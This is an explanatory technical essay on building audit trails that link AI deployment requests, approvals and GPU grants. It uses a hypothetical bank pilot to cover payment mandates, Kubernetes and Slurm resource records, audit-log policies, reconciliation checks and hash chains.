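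A program may be able to check only a small part of an intent. In an example from AP2, the description is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", and the fields for merchants and products are empty. A program could check that the shoes were refundable and that the agent bought them before the deadline, but the example has no fields for colour, size or coolness.

The newer AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* no longer has a separate intent mandate. It defines a checkout mandate for the purchase and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be *open*, with limits that the user approves in advance, or *closed*, with the details of one exact transaction. The protocol covers payments only, but the bank could adapt the idea:

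1. The agent drafts an open mandate for the mortgage assistant, with limits of eight GPUs, 30 days and 5% of customers.
2. The employee reads the limits on a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved, and signs them.
3. The agent prepares the exact deployment request, signs it with its own key and submits it with the employee's mandate.
4. The platform checks the request against every limit and returns a signed receipt, whether it accepts or refuses.

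The separate screen is there because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. An agent that controlled the display could show the employee one set of limits and get a signature on another. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants it to buy, and the user to approve this, before the agent acts alone. The bank employee could then notice that the agent had chosen eight GPUs.

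Signing a limit makes it harder to dispute but no easier to check. Anyone who adds a new kind of limit to AP2 has to define its type, its data format and how to evaluate it. This is easy for "no more than eight GPUs", but for "will not recommend a mortgage", somebody would first have to write a reliable test for recommendations.

The bank would also need its own rules for keeping the mandates, because AP2's specification does not cover retention or dispute handling. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related shopping standard that stores mandates as evidence of consent, notes that parties may verify a mandate days or months later.

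Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a format it developed with Google and describes as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that resolving disputes will require knowing what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A signed mandate can help answer these questions, but it cannot show that the employee was honest about the purpose.

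### What if the requester lies?

A team can describe a deployment as a customer pilot while planning something else, and no one can detect this from a code, a specification or a signature when the request arrives. Stated intent is therefore worth recording mainly for uses other than proving what people really want.

The usual reply is that a recorded purpose is a commitment that an auditor can compare with what the team later does, whatever the team was thinking at the time.

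Denmark's health system makes this kind of comparison. A doctor who opens a patient's record is presumed to be treating that patient. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, the system looks for evidence of treatment in hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners and referrals to specialists. If it finds none, the patient receives a letter. Auditors also check random samples of the logs and detect a small number of abuses each year, some of which lead to criminal sentences. An American hospital made a similar comparison in 2018. As *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports, its monitoring system flagged 444 employees in seven months for opening, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating.

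Both systems work because the evidence of treatment comes from records other than the doctor's own statement. The bank would need equally independent evidence, and how easily it could get this depends on the lie:

| What the team stated | What it actually did | What could expose the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of customers | Served 40% | The platform's traffic settings |
| Explains mortgages, does not recommend them | Recommended the most profitable one | A sample of conversations |
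| Tests whether the answers are good enough | Collected customers' questions to train a marketing model | Records of who copied the conversations, and where to |

In the marketing example, the GPUs, the dates and the share of customers could all match the request even if the stated purpose was false. An auditor can catch a false purpose only if the real one leaves different traces in records that the team does not control, and somebody checks those records.

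Treating intent as a commitment also gives people a reason to be vague. If a team's commitment is only "to improve customer service", it can never be shown to have broken it. The approver has to refuse such statements, and software could help spot them. Islam and Calheiros' system flags a request to run a service "somewhere sensible with good performance" as ambiguous instead of guessing what it means. A similar check on purposes would probably make more mistakes, because it would have to judge language that is much less technical.

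An honest pilot can grow without a new request, so a mismatch does not prove that anybody lied, and the auditor would have to ask why it happened. But without a recorded limit of 5%, an auditor who found the assistant serving 40% of customers might not know to ask.

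## How can the record show what was actually granted?

An auditor can check the bank team's stated limits only against a record of what the platform gave the team. That record can be hard to interpret because a platform may approve a request before it has found the hardware, or assign GPUs that the model barely uses.

### Requested, admitted, allocated and consumed

Suppose each copy of the mortgage assistant runs on one of the four GPUs that the platform granted. One GPU fails after four days and the operator takes two days to replace it. While the team holds the GPUs, they are busy a fifth of the time. An auditor could then report four different totals, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour):

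| Quantity | What it measures | Bank's figures | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | What the team asked for | 8 GPUs × 30 days × 24 hours | 5,760 |
| Admitted | What the platform agreed to let the team run | 4 GPUs × 14 days × 24 hours | 1,344 |
| Allocated | The specific GPUs the team held, for as long as it held them | 1,344 minus 48 for the failed GPU | 1,296 |
| Consumed | How much the GPUs worked | A fifth of 1,296 | About 259 |

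The team was granted 23% of the GPU-hours it requested. Halving the number of GPUs removed 2,880 GPU-hours, and the shorter period removed another 1,536. The record should include the number of GPUs and the dates as well as the total, because eight GPUs for one week would also come to 1,344 GPU-hours.

A record of admission doesn't show that a deployment received a GPU. Kueue, an open-source queueing system for Kubernetes, admits work in two phases, according to Kueue's *Admission*. It first checks whether the team's quota covers the request and reserves that part of the quota. It then waits for any extra checks the administrator has set up. After that, Kubernetes can create the Pods, which are its units of running software (here, one Pod for each copy of the assistant). Kueue's *Concepts* warns readers not to confuse reserving quota with scheduling Pods. If Kueue admitted the assistant on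 Monday, it may not have had a GPU until Tuesday. Admission also doesn't show that a person approved the deployment, since software can admit anything that fits the quota.

Even the requested figure may differ from what the team wrote. Kueue's *Workload* explains that Kueue can fill in default values and add overhead before calculating how much quota a workload needs. Kueue can also admit less than a team asked for. Kueue's *Run A Kubernetes Job* describes partial admission, in which a team sets a job's preferred and minimum sizes, and Kueue shrinks the job only if it can neither borrow unused quota nor evict other work. The bank's cut from eight to four looks similar, but partial admission is for jobs that run to completion, and the assistant runs continuously.

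A job can use far less computing power than it was allocated. *Kant* (2025), a paper on a scheduler for large AI clusters, measures allocation separately from use with an allocation ratio, the number of allocated GPUs divided by the total. It notes that a job can hold eight GPUs and do little computing, for instance because it is waiting for data. *DeepShare* (2026) measured average compute utilisation of 19.8% over a week in a university cluster of 219 GPUs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half the jobs on a GPU cluster used less than 5% of the chips' main processing units on average, and that about 80% ran for a significantly different time from the one they had requested. The last two studies looked at shared research clusters, so their figures are a poor guide to how busy a bank's assistant would be.

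Consumption data can still help an auditor. If the GPUs are idle most of the time, the team will struggle to justify asking for eight again. If they are fully busy at three in the morning, when few customers are asking about mortgages, somebody may be using them for something else, though the measurements cannot show what.

These measurements also tend to sit in a separate system. *The AI_INFN Platform* (Anderlini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kubernetes platform for Italian physicists that uses Kueue for batch jobs but collects GPU measurements with Nvidia's monitoring software and a database called Prometheus. Hourly summaries are more practical for an audit trail than every reading, because four GPUs measured at the 100-millisecond interval used in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* would produce about 48 million readings of each measure in 14 days.

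### Requests and allocations in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can record which GPU each copy of a model received through Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), a system for requesting and sharing hardware. A program requests hardware with an object called a ResourceClaim. According to Kubernetes' *ResourceClaim* documentation, the claim's specification contains the request, and nobody can change it after creation. The claim's status contains the result, including the name of each allocated device.

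The request can be a prioritised list. Kubernetes (2026) gives the example of asking for an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, and accepting the older A100 if no H100 is available. For one copy of the bank's assistant, the claim might look like this, with some fields left out:

```
spec:
  devices:
    requests:
    - name: gpu
      firstAvailable:
      - name: first-choice
        deviceClassName: h100.bank.example
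      - name: second-choice
        deviceClassName: a100.bank.example
status:
  allocation:
    devices:
      results:
      - request: gpu/second-choice
        driver: gpu.bank.example
        pool: machine-7
        device: gpu-3
```

The scheduler tried the H100 first, could not use one, and allocated an A100 called gpu-3. The `request` line shows which choice it made. If neither GPU had been available, the Pod would have waited.

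This result does not prove that every H100 in the cluster was busy. When several machines could run a Pod, the scheduler scores each one, and Kubernetes' *DRA API Objects* lists the rank of the available choice as only one input to that score. The scheduler also decides separately for each Pod, so two copies of the assistant could get H100s while the other two get A100s. A list can also change the number of devices, for example by accepting two smaller GPUs in place of one large one. A record of "four GPUs" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the models.

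The claims would not show that the bank had cut the request from eight GPUs to four. After the cut, the deployment pipeline would create four copies of the assistant, each with a claim for one GPU. Kubernetes would never receive the number eight, which would appear only in the original deployment request.

A claim's specification also has no field for duration, so the 14-day limit has to come from somewhere else. The status has a field for the time of allocation, but Kubernetes may leave it empty. If Kubernetes generated the claims from a template, as it normally would for separate copies, it deletes each one when its Pod ends, so the platform needs to copy the status into the audit trail before then. The platform also needs to link the claim to the person whose request led to it. A signed receipt from the hardware would be better evidence that the name "gpu-3" refers to a particular chip.

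How much of this is available depends on the Kubernetes version. The project has committed to keeping stable features, but it may still change beta ones.

| Feature | Status | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Core of DRA | Stable since 1.34 | The request and the allocated devices |
| Prioritised lists | Stable since 1.36 | Which choice the scheduler made |
| Administrative access | Stable since 1.36 | Whether a claim had privileged access to devices |
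| Device status | Stable since 1.37 | The condition of each device, if its driver reports it |
| Time of allocation | Beta in 1.37 | When the scheduler assigned the devices |

The documentation gives two different versions for the first row. Kubernetes (2025) announced the core as stable in version 1.34, but Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* gives 1.35, and the Kubernetes table of features has a separate stable entry for each. Probably the core became stable in 1.34 and administrators lost the ability to turn it off in 1.35. Device status is much newer. Kubernetes (2026) announced it as stable only in September, so many clusters probably don't have the stable version yet.

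### Requests and allocations in Slurm

Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers and research clusters, makes a similar distinction in its accounting records. Debian's *sacct*, the manual for the command that displays these records, defines two fields for Slurm's trackable resources (TRES). ReqTRES is the minimum that a job requested at submission, and AllocTRES is what it received once it started. Other fields hold the time limit, the actual run time, and the full command that submitted the job. Fields whose names begin with TRESUsage record consumption.

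An auditor can misread Slurm's records in several ways. Slurm does not track GPUs by default, so an administrator has to add them to the tracked resources. If the auditor displays only whole jobs, without their steps, consumption appears as zero. When Slurm puts a job back in the queue, it resets the submission time, so the auditor has to request duplicate entries to find the original time.

The two fields can also disagree for no obvious reason. Wickham (2020), in *understanding sacct output of job data wrt GRES (and an anomaly)*, asked SchedMD, which develops Slurm, about a 16-second job. ReqTRES showed one machine and four GPUs, while AllocTRES showed two machines and eight GPUs. Slurm's older GPU fields showed eight for both the request and the allocation. One entry also listed a GPU model that the machine did not have.

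Hilton, the SchedMD engineer who handled the ticket, called the extra machine "weird" and asked how the user had submitted the job. Wickham had only Slurm's record. Hilton advised him to trust AllocTRES and explained that the older fields, which SchedMD planned to remove, repeated the whole job's figure on every line. Hilton then closed the ticket without explaining the extra machine.

The job may have asked for four GPUs per machine and *at least* one machine, though neither of them raised this possibility. ReqTRES holds minimums, so it would show one machine and four GPUs even if Slurm could allocate more. That would fit the GPU figures, but nobody can confirm it without the original command. A single job from 2020 is not evidence that such mismatches are common, but it illustrates why a trail should keep the original request as well as the scheduler's summary of it.

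Administrators can also change some of these records afterwards. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for Slurm's account-management command, describes an option to alter the TRES of a completed job and warns that "the original value will be lost afterwards". It later lists the only fields that anyone can change after a job ends, and TRES is not among them. The warning makes it more likely that the list is incomplete, but an auditor should test this on the version in use.

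Users can edit some fields of their own finished jobs, including the comment. If the bank kept the team's stated intent there, the team could rewrite it after a complaint.

Repairing the record can destroy information, even when the operator is honest. Slurm sometimes loses track of a job and leaves it marked as running. An operator can fix this with a command that sets the job's end time to the latest of its submission, eligibility and start times. A job that held four GPUs for ten days could then appear to have ended the moment it started. The bank could guard against this by copying the record of each allocation, as it happens, to a store that Slurm's administrators cannot edit.

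### Permissions and other parts of the grant

A record of the grant has to cover what the model may do as well as the hardware it runs on. These details are usually spread over several systems:

| Part of the grant | Example for the bank | Where the platform usually keeps it | What can mislead an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 12 of the assistant | Deployment settings or a model registry | A label such as "latest" can refer to a different file next week |
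| Share of customers | 5% | Traffic settings | Somebody can raise it without adding a GPU |
| Network access | The product database, but not the internet | Firewall or network rules | A rule may cover a whole group of programs and not mention the assistant |
| Access to data | Mortgage terms, but not customers' accounts | The identity system and the database's own settings | A service account may inherit access from a group |
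| Tools | A repayment calculator, but not the payment system | The assistant's configuration | The tool's own service account may have wider access than the assistant |
| Rate limit | 20 questions per second | The gateway that receives customers' questions | The limit may apply to each copy or to all of them together |

The record should identify the model version with a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the model file that changes if the file does. The platform should also save the data access permissions that were in force when the assistant started, including any that came from groups. The name of the service account is not enough, because an administrator can change what that account may do.

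Schedulers record a few permissions as well as hardware. A Kubernetes claim can request administrative access, which lets a program use devices that other programs are already using. The claim's specification and its result both show this setting, and only users with access to specially labelled parts of the cluster can request it. If one of the assistant's claims had this setting, an auditor should ask why a customer pilot needed it. Slurm records the quality of service a job requested and, in a separate field, the one it got. An administrator can attach limits to each quality of service, so if the two fields differ, the job may have run under different limits from those requested.

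### How a grant changes over time

A snapshot records the grant at one moment, but platforms adjust running deployments all the time. Autoscaling, which adds and removes copies of a model as demand changes, is probably the most common reason. Suppose the assistant holds four GPUs for 12 hours during the day and one for the 12 hours overnight, for a total of 840 GPU-hours over 14 days. An auditor who multiplied a midday snapshot by 14 days would get 1,344, and one who used a midnight snapshot would get 336. By default, the autoscaler in Kubernetes 1.37 can reduce a program to zero copies, so a snapshot might even suggest that nobody had deployed the assistant.

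Preemption, in which a scheduler evicts running work to make room for something else, has a similar effect. On the Italian physicists' platform, Kueue automatically evicts batch jobs when researchers working interactively need the hardware. Kueue counts evictions by reason but does not keep their times, so an auditor could see that a workload had lost its GPUs to preemption twice but not for how long. The Kubernetes scheduler does not itself preempt Pods that use DRA devices, but a Pod can still be evicted automatically if an administrator or driver marks its device as faulty.

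A workload can also get better hardware after it starts. Kueue's *Concurrent Admission* describes how a workload can start on a less preferred type of hardware and move to a better one when Kueue can admit it there. Kueue's *Elastic Workloads* covers jobs that change size while they run. In both cases, a record of the first allocation is correct when made but soon out of date.

Renewals are harder to spot because they may not look like changes. The bank could enforce its 14-day limit by setting Kueue's maximum execution time to 1,209,600 seconds. Kueue deactivates a workload that exceeds this limit, then resets its accumulated time to zero. If somebody reactivated the assistant, it could apparently run for another 14 days under the same setting. Each copy may also have its own clock, because Kueue creates one workload per Pod for a continuously running service. The auditor would have to compare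 every copy's dates with the grant.

The audit trail therefore needs a series of grant records, with a new entry whenever the hardware, model version, permissions, share of customers or end date changes. Each entry should contain:

- the time the change took effect
- the old and new values, including the names and models of the GPUs
- the cause, such as an approved request, an autoscaling rule, a fault or an expiry
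- the person or program that made the change
- the deployment request that allowed it

For an autoscaled model, the trail should also include the minimum and maximum number of copies, since an approver can realistically agree to these limits. The approver does not have to approve each change within them, but the platform should still log every one.

For the bank's pilot without autoscaling, the hardware part of the series would be short:

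| When | GPUs held | Cause | GPU-hours until the next entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of day 1 | 4 | Pilot begins | 384 |
| Start of day 5 | 3 | A GPU fails | 144 |
| Start of day 7 | 4 | The operator replaces it | 768 |
| End of day 14 | 0 | The grant expires | None |

These entries add up to the 1,296 GPU-hours allocated, and the second entry explains the 48 GPU-hours that the team was entitled to but never received. The series also needs entries for the traffic settings, because the table would look the same if the team had raised the share of customers to 20% on day 8 and the four GPUs had handled the load.

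## How are request, approval and grant linked?

To check whether the bank's mortgage assistant stayed within its limits, an auditor needs the deployment request, the approval and the grant. These are usually in different systems: the platform's entry point receives the request, an approval tool stores the decision, and Kubernetes runs the model and assigns its GPUs. Matching them by name and date is unreliable because the same team may deploy the same model twice in a month.

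The usual solution is a correlation identifier, a value that every system copies into its own records. If the platform numbers the request DR-2041 and that number is also on the approval and the running model, a single search finds all three. Getting the number through Kubernetes is the hard part, because several programs act in turn and none of them needs it.

### Where the link breaks in Kubernetes

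Suppose an approver has agreed to four GPUs, with one copy of the assistant on each. Kubernetes turns one instruction into a series of actions by different programs:

1. The deployment pipeline creates a Deployment, an object that specifies the software and the number of copies.
2. A controller, which is a program that reacts to objects of a certain kind, creates a ReplicaSet to keep that number of copies running.
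3. Another controller creates four Pods, one for each copy.
4. The resourceclaim-controller generates a ResourceClaim for each Pod.
5. The scheduler picks a GPU for each claim and writes its name into the claim.
6. The scheduler places each Pod on a machine that can use its GPU.

This takes at least 18 calls to the API server: one for the Deployment, one for the ReplicaSet, and four each for the Pods, claims, allocations and placements. Kubernetes gives each call a unique audit ID, which links the log entries for different stages of that call, such as its arrival and completion, but doesn't link it to the other calls.

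The account also changes, because only the first call is made by the pipeline's account and the rest are made by the controllers and the scheduler. For example, a log entry that a user posted on the Kubernetes forum in 2022 (*If HPA is not enabled, why does deployment automatically set replica to 0?*) shows that the account `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:replicaset-controller` deleted a Pod. An auditor who searched the log for the pipeline's account would find the Deployment but none of the GPUs.

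Franzil, Armani and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness*, measured how many log entries one action can produce. On a cluster of three machines, creating a Deployment produced 16 further entries on average, often with no direct link between them, and many could equally have come from other actions. Deleting a namespace, a named section of a cluster, produced even more, with 408 entries from three deletions. In a large, busy cluster, entries from other teams' work would also be mixed in.

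### Following owner references back to the request

Kubernetes does link most of these objects to each other. As Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains, an object that depends on another has an owner reference in its metadata, which Kubernetes normally fills in automatically. Kubernetes' *OwnerReference v1 meta* lists the owner's kind, name and UID (a unique identifier) among the required fields. Since the references point from an object to its owner, an auditor has to start with the GPU and work backwards:

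| From | To | What the auditor follows |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | ResourceClaim | The GPU's name in the claim's status |
| ResourceClaim | Pod | The claim's name in the Pod's status |
| Pod | ReplicaSet | An owner reference |
| ReplicaSet | Deployment | An owner reference |
| Deployment | Deployment request | The number DR-2041, if the pipeline wrote it on the Deployment |

The UID matters because names can be reused. According to Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs*, a new object can take the name of a deleted one, but every object created over a cluster's lifetime has a different UID. If the bank ran one Deployment called "mortgage-assistant" in January and another in March, an auditor who had only the name could confuse them.

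Kubernetes' *KEP-5729* (2025) changes the second row by letting a group of Pods share one claim. The claim's owner reference then leads to the group, so the auditor has to find the Pods through a field in each one that names its group. The feature is in beta in version 1.37 and off by default.

The last row depends entirely on the bank. Kubernetes has no object for a deployment request, so the owner references stop at the Deployment. The pipeline can add DR-2041 to the Deployment as an annotation, which is a free-form note (separate from annotations on audit events). But anyone with permission to edit the Deployment can change the note, and a Deployment that an engineer creates by hand probably won't have one. People can also edit owner references by hand, though they rarely need to.

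Once the operator has deleted the Deployment, an auditor can follow this path only through the audit log or copies the platform made at the time.

### What the audit log holds at each level

Kubernetes has four audit levels. An administrator writes rules that assign a level to each kind of request, and the first matching rule applies.

| Level | What the log holds | What an auditor could learn about the bank's Deployment |
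|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metadata | The account, time, action and target, but no bodies | The pipeline created a Deployment, but the number of copies and DR-2041 are missing |
| Request | The metadata and the request body | The pipeline asked for four copies under DR-2041 |
| RequestResponse | The metadata and both bodies | The same, plus the UID and anything that Kubernetes filled in or changed |

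At the Metadata level, the log therefore omits the correlation identifier. It also omits the owner references, which are in the bodies of the requests that create the ReplicaSet and the Pods.

The request body and the response body can differ. Kubernetes records the request body as the client sent it, before filling in default values and running admission plug-ins, which can alter or reject the request. The response body contains the resulting object. For example, if the pipeline asks for the version of the assistant labelled "latest" and a plug-in replaces that label with the hash of a particular file, the request body will contain "latest" and the response body will contain the hash. An auditor needs both bodies to see what the pipeline asked for and what Kubernetes accepted.

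The response body is also the safest place to find a new object's UID, because the server typically generates the UID when it creates the object, according to Kubernetes' *ObjectMeta*. The response body also helps with partial updates, because the body of a patch request contains only the changes, such as a new number of copies, not the whole object.

A bank that copied the example policy in the Kubernetes documentation would lose much of this. The example logs both bodies for Pods, but Deployments and ResourceClaims belong to API groups that it doesn't mention, so they fall under its final rule, which logs only metadata. The log would show that the scheduler had updated a claim but not which GPU it had chosen. A better policy for the bank might include this rule:

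```
- level: RequestResponse
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
  resources:
  - group: "apps"
    resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale", "replicasets"]
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods", "pods/status", "pods/binding"]
  - group: "resource.k8s.io"
    resources: ["resourceclaims", "resourceclaims/status"]
```

The entries with a slash are needed because a rule for "resourceclaims" does not cover changes to a claim's status, where the scheduler writes the allocation. The bank would need another rule for whatever object sets the assistant's share of customers.

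An auditor might also mistake the log's "decision" annotation for an approval. Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations* describes this annotation, which has the value "allow" or "forbid", and a "reason" annotation. Both concern the account's access rights, not a person's approval of the pilot.

### Can software restore or carry the link?

Franzil and colleagues built a program called K8NTEXT that regroups log lines after they are recorded. A neural network reads the log in windows of up to 60 lines and predicts what type of action caused each line. The program then separates individual actions of the same type, mainly by matching object names and owner references. If these don't show which action a line belongs to, the program can divide the lines evenly among the possible actions, in order. For example, if there are two lines and two possible actions, it assigns one line to each.

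The predictions had an F1 score of about 0.98 in the main tests. Accuracy was only 65% to 70% on the final part of the dataset, which was mostly rarely used objects and custom resources (object types that add-ons define). K8NTEXT does not reconstruct links for custom resources. Kueue's records of admission are custom resources, so the program would not help much with the step where the bank's request passes its quota check.

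Dividing log lines evenly may be good enough for an engineer looking for a fault, but it is poor evidence of who was responsible. If two teams deployed models in the same minute, the program could attribute one team's lines to the other. An audit trail that uses reconstructed links should mark them as inferred.

Several projects instead pass an identifier from object to object as changes spread. *Distributed Tracing for Cascading Changes of Objects in the Kubernetes Control Plane* (2024) proposes putting an identifier in each object's metadata, which controllers copy to the objects they update. A separate server analyses the logs to follow the changes. If changes with different identifiers affect the same object, the object gets a new identifier. This would matter for the bank if, say, an autoscaler and a new deployment request both altered the assistant at about the same time.

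No settled standard exists yet for linking request, approval and grant. In *KEP-5915*, Kubernetes contributor artem-tkachuk proposes storing a common tracing format in object annotations, but the proposal is an open pull request. *Tracing Without Requests*, a June 2026 talk at DevConf.CZ, describes controllers that add the same format to the objects they create, so that one trace covers building, testing and releasing software. Chan (2023) describes Kelemetry, a ByteDance system that traces a Kubernetes object through its whole life and its interactions with other objects.

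A correlation identifier can also cover what people do inside a running copy. If an engineer opens a command session in one of the assistant's containers, Kubernetes does not by default pass the engineer's identity into the session. CNCF's *Auditing user activity in pods and nodes with the Security Profiles Operator* (2025), from the foundation that maintains Kubernetes, describes an add-on that puts the API request's identifier into the session. An auditor can then trace the session's commands to the request that opened it, and so to the engineer.

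All of these tools trace what software did. The approver decides outside them, so the bank still needs DR-2041 to link that decision to the rest of the audit trail.

### A trail that includes decisions

Ojewale and colleagues put technical events and human decisions in the same record. Their design has three layers.

The *capture* layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code that write events from tools an organisation already uses. Deployment tools write events such as DeploymentStarted, DeploymentCompleted, RolloutChanged and ServingConfigChanged. Training and monitoring tools write others, such as Evaluation and IncidentOpened. People's decisions are events too, of three types:

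- **Approval** authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout.
- **RiskWaiver** permits a departure from a standard control, within limits of time or scope.
- **Attestation** is a statement that somebody makes, for instance about licensing or the completeness of an evaluation.

Each decision event records the person responsible, their reasons, the models or deployments concerned, any conditions, and supporting documents such as tickets. A waiver can therefore be searched for in the same way as a deployment, unlike one recorded only in someone's email.

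The *store* layer keeps the events in order and links them with hashes so that later changes are detectable. If an organisation can't share its log, it can publish a signed pointer to an event and a few non-sensitive fields. For example, the developer of the bank's base model could let the bank refer to a training or evaluation record without sharing the data behind it.

The *use* layer lets auditors check the hashes, assemble a timeline for one deployment, compare two releases, and export selected events as evidence. The system can log each export as another event, which creates a record of who looked at what.

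All events share a core schema:

| Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `event_id`, `timestamp`, `event_type` | Identify the event |
| `system`, `actor` | Identify where it came from and who or what acted |
| `model_id`, `dataset_id`, `deployment_id` | Link it to other events |
| `details` | Hold everything specific to this type of event |
| `prev_hash`, `curr_hash`, optional `sig` | Help to detect later changes |

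Organisations can add fields and rules through profiles for particular sectors or levels of risk. For example, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a high-risk profile might require an Approval covering the deployment before any DeploymentCompleted event. The core design does not require this rule.

The schema is less suited to deployment requests. It has no request identifier, and the listed event types do not include a request, a refusal or a grant of hardware. The bank would have to use the `details` field to record that the team had asked for eight GPUs and received four, and every organisation might write this differently. The single `actor` field also has no obvious place for the employee, the agent and the pipeline together. A profile could fill these gaps by adding a `request_id`, a field for the delegation chain and three or four new event types.

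Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library, `llm-audit-trail`. It can record training runs through Hugging Face's training software, register datasets, and log metadata about the questions a running model receives. A command-line tool prompts people for the details of approvals, waivers and attestations. It also suggests recent identifiers from the log, which should reduce typing errors that would break a link. The library stores everything in a text file, and an auditor can verify the file's hashes and filter its events.

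An engineer can log deployments by calling the library's general logger from a script. The paper describes no connection to Kubernetes or another scheduler, and no code that enforces the example rule about approvals. The paper presents the library as a proof of concept that covers a representative part of the design.

The library is good evidence that such a trail is feasible, at least for one team using common tools. The paper calls the integration effort modest but does not measure it, and no organisation tried the system in a field trial. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future work the questions of how auditors would use the records and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour.

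### The bank's records, joined together

With a request number and a few extra event types, the bank's trail could look like this:

```
REQUEST DR-2041
  time:       2 March, 09:14
  requester:  employee-417, mortgage team
  sent by:    mortgage-agent, through deployment-pipeline
  intent:     customer pilot; explain mortgages, do not recommend them
  asked for:  version 12, 8 GPUs, 30 days, 5% of customers

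APPROVAL AP-318, for DR-2041
  time:       4 March, 15:40
  approver:   employee-102, model risk team
  limits:     version 12, 4 GPUs, 14 days, 5% of customers
  reason:     a smaller pilot is enough to judge the answers

GRANT GR-877, for DR-2041, under AP-318
  start:      9 March, 00:00
  end:        23 March, 00:00
  object:     Deployment "mortgage-assistant", with its UID
  given:      version 12, 4 A100 GPUs (listed by name), 5% of customers

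CHANGE CH-12, to GR-877, for DR-2041
  time:       16 March, 11:05
  made by:    employee-417
  change:     share of customers from 5% to 20%
  approval:   none found
```

The platform's entry point records the request, the approval tool records the decision, and a program that reads Kubernetes and the traffic settings records the grant and its changes. The GPU failure on day 5 would have its own change record.

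The reason in AP-318 also shows that the approver, and not a shortage of hardware, cut the request to four GPUs.

Every record includes the request number, DR-2041, even though CH-12 could be linked to the request through the grant, GR-877. An auditor can therefore still find the change if the grant record is missing. However, the number shows only that a record belongs to the request. CH-12 includes DR-2041, but neither the request nor its approval, AP-318, permits deployment to 20% of customers, so the record needs a separate line for the approval.

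### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing requests, approvals and grants to find those that don't match. Let R be the set of requests, A the approvals, G the grants including their later changes, and U the observed uses of the model. The main comparisons are then:

| Comparison | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Grants without requests | {g ∈ G : request(g) ∉ R} |
| Grants above approval | {g ∈ G : g exceeds any limit in approval(g) at any time} |
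| Approvals never used | {a ∈ A : no g ∈ G has approval(g) = a} |
| Use outside the stated intent | {u ∈ U : u does not fit intent(request(u))} |

Suppose an auditor runs these on the bank's records in April.

A comparison of grants with requests finds no grant without a request in the four records, because GR-877 belongs to DR-2041. If an engineer had also started a fifth copy of the assistant by hand on another GPU, the comparison would find it only if the auditor took the list of grants from Kubernetes' own log. The pipeline's records would not include a copy started outside the pipeline. Even with Kubernetes' log, the comparison would miss the fifth copy if the engineer had labeled it DR-2041.

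**Grants above approval.** Comparing grants with approvals finds CH-12, which granted 20% when only 5% was approved. It would also find the engineer's fifth copy if the auditor added up all the grants under AP-318 and compared the total of five GPUs with the limit of four. The auditor has to check each limit separately and at every point in time, since total GPU-hours can stay within the approval while the team exceeds another limit. The comparison covers only the limits that the approval sets. AP-318 does not specify a GPU model, so four much faster chips would pass.

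The rule that Ojewale and colleagues suggest also checks the order of events. The bank's initial deployment passes because it was approved on 4 March and started on 9 March. The change on 16 March passes too, even though nobody approved it, because the rule covers only DeploymentCompleted events, and increasing the share of customers is a RolloutChanged event. The bank would need a second rule for changes that widen a model's audience.

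**Approvals never used.** The comparison finds no unused approvals here. If the team had abandoned the pilot, the comparison would have listed AP-318, and the operator could have cancelled it so that nobody could use it months later in different circumstances. The comparison does not detect partly used approvals, so it misses the 48 GPU-hours lost when a GPU failed.

**Use outside the stated intent.** The traffic settings again show 20%, compared with the 5% the team had stated. Mortgage recommendations would be found only by reading a sample of conversations, and a small sample can miss them. If the assistant recommended a mortgage in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing no recommendations. A sample of 200 would reduce the chance of missing them to about 2%, if the reader recognises every recommendation.

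When the auditor asks about the 20%, employee-417 might reply that the approver agreed to it by email, and produce the message. In that case, the deployment was within its limits but the record was incomplete. If the bank had run the comparisons every night instead of only in April, someone could have asked about the 20% on 17 March, when the pilot had six days left.

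## How can an auditor tell whether the record is complete and unaltered?

Reconciliation is only as reliable as the records an auditor compares. Suppose somebody at the bank wants to hide the increase from 5% to 20% of customers. They could edit the grant, GR-877, to show 20% from the start. They could delete CH-12, the record of the change. Or they could change the traffic settings by a route that creates no record.

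If the bank sets up cryptography properly, an auditor can use it to detect edits and deletions, which damage the record's *integrity*, but not changes that nobody recorded, which damage its *completeness*.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the data gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

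A hash chain links records by mixing the previous record's hash into the next one. If rᵢ is a record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

The first record has no predecessor, so the software library by Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a hash. For three of the bank's records, the chain would be:

```
h1 = H(AP-318 ‖ "GENESIS")    approval for 5% of customers
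h2 = H(GR-877 ‖ h1)           grant for 5%
h3 = H(CH-12  ‖ h2)           change from 5% to 20%
```

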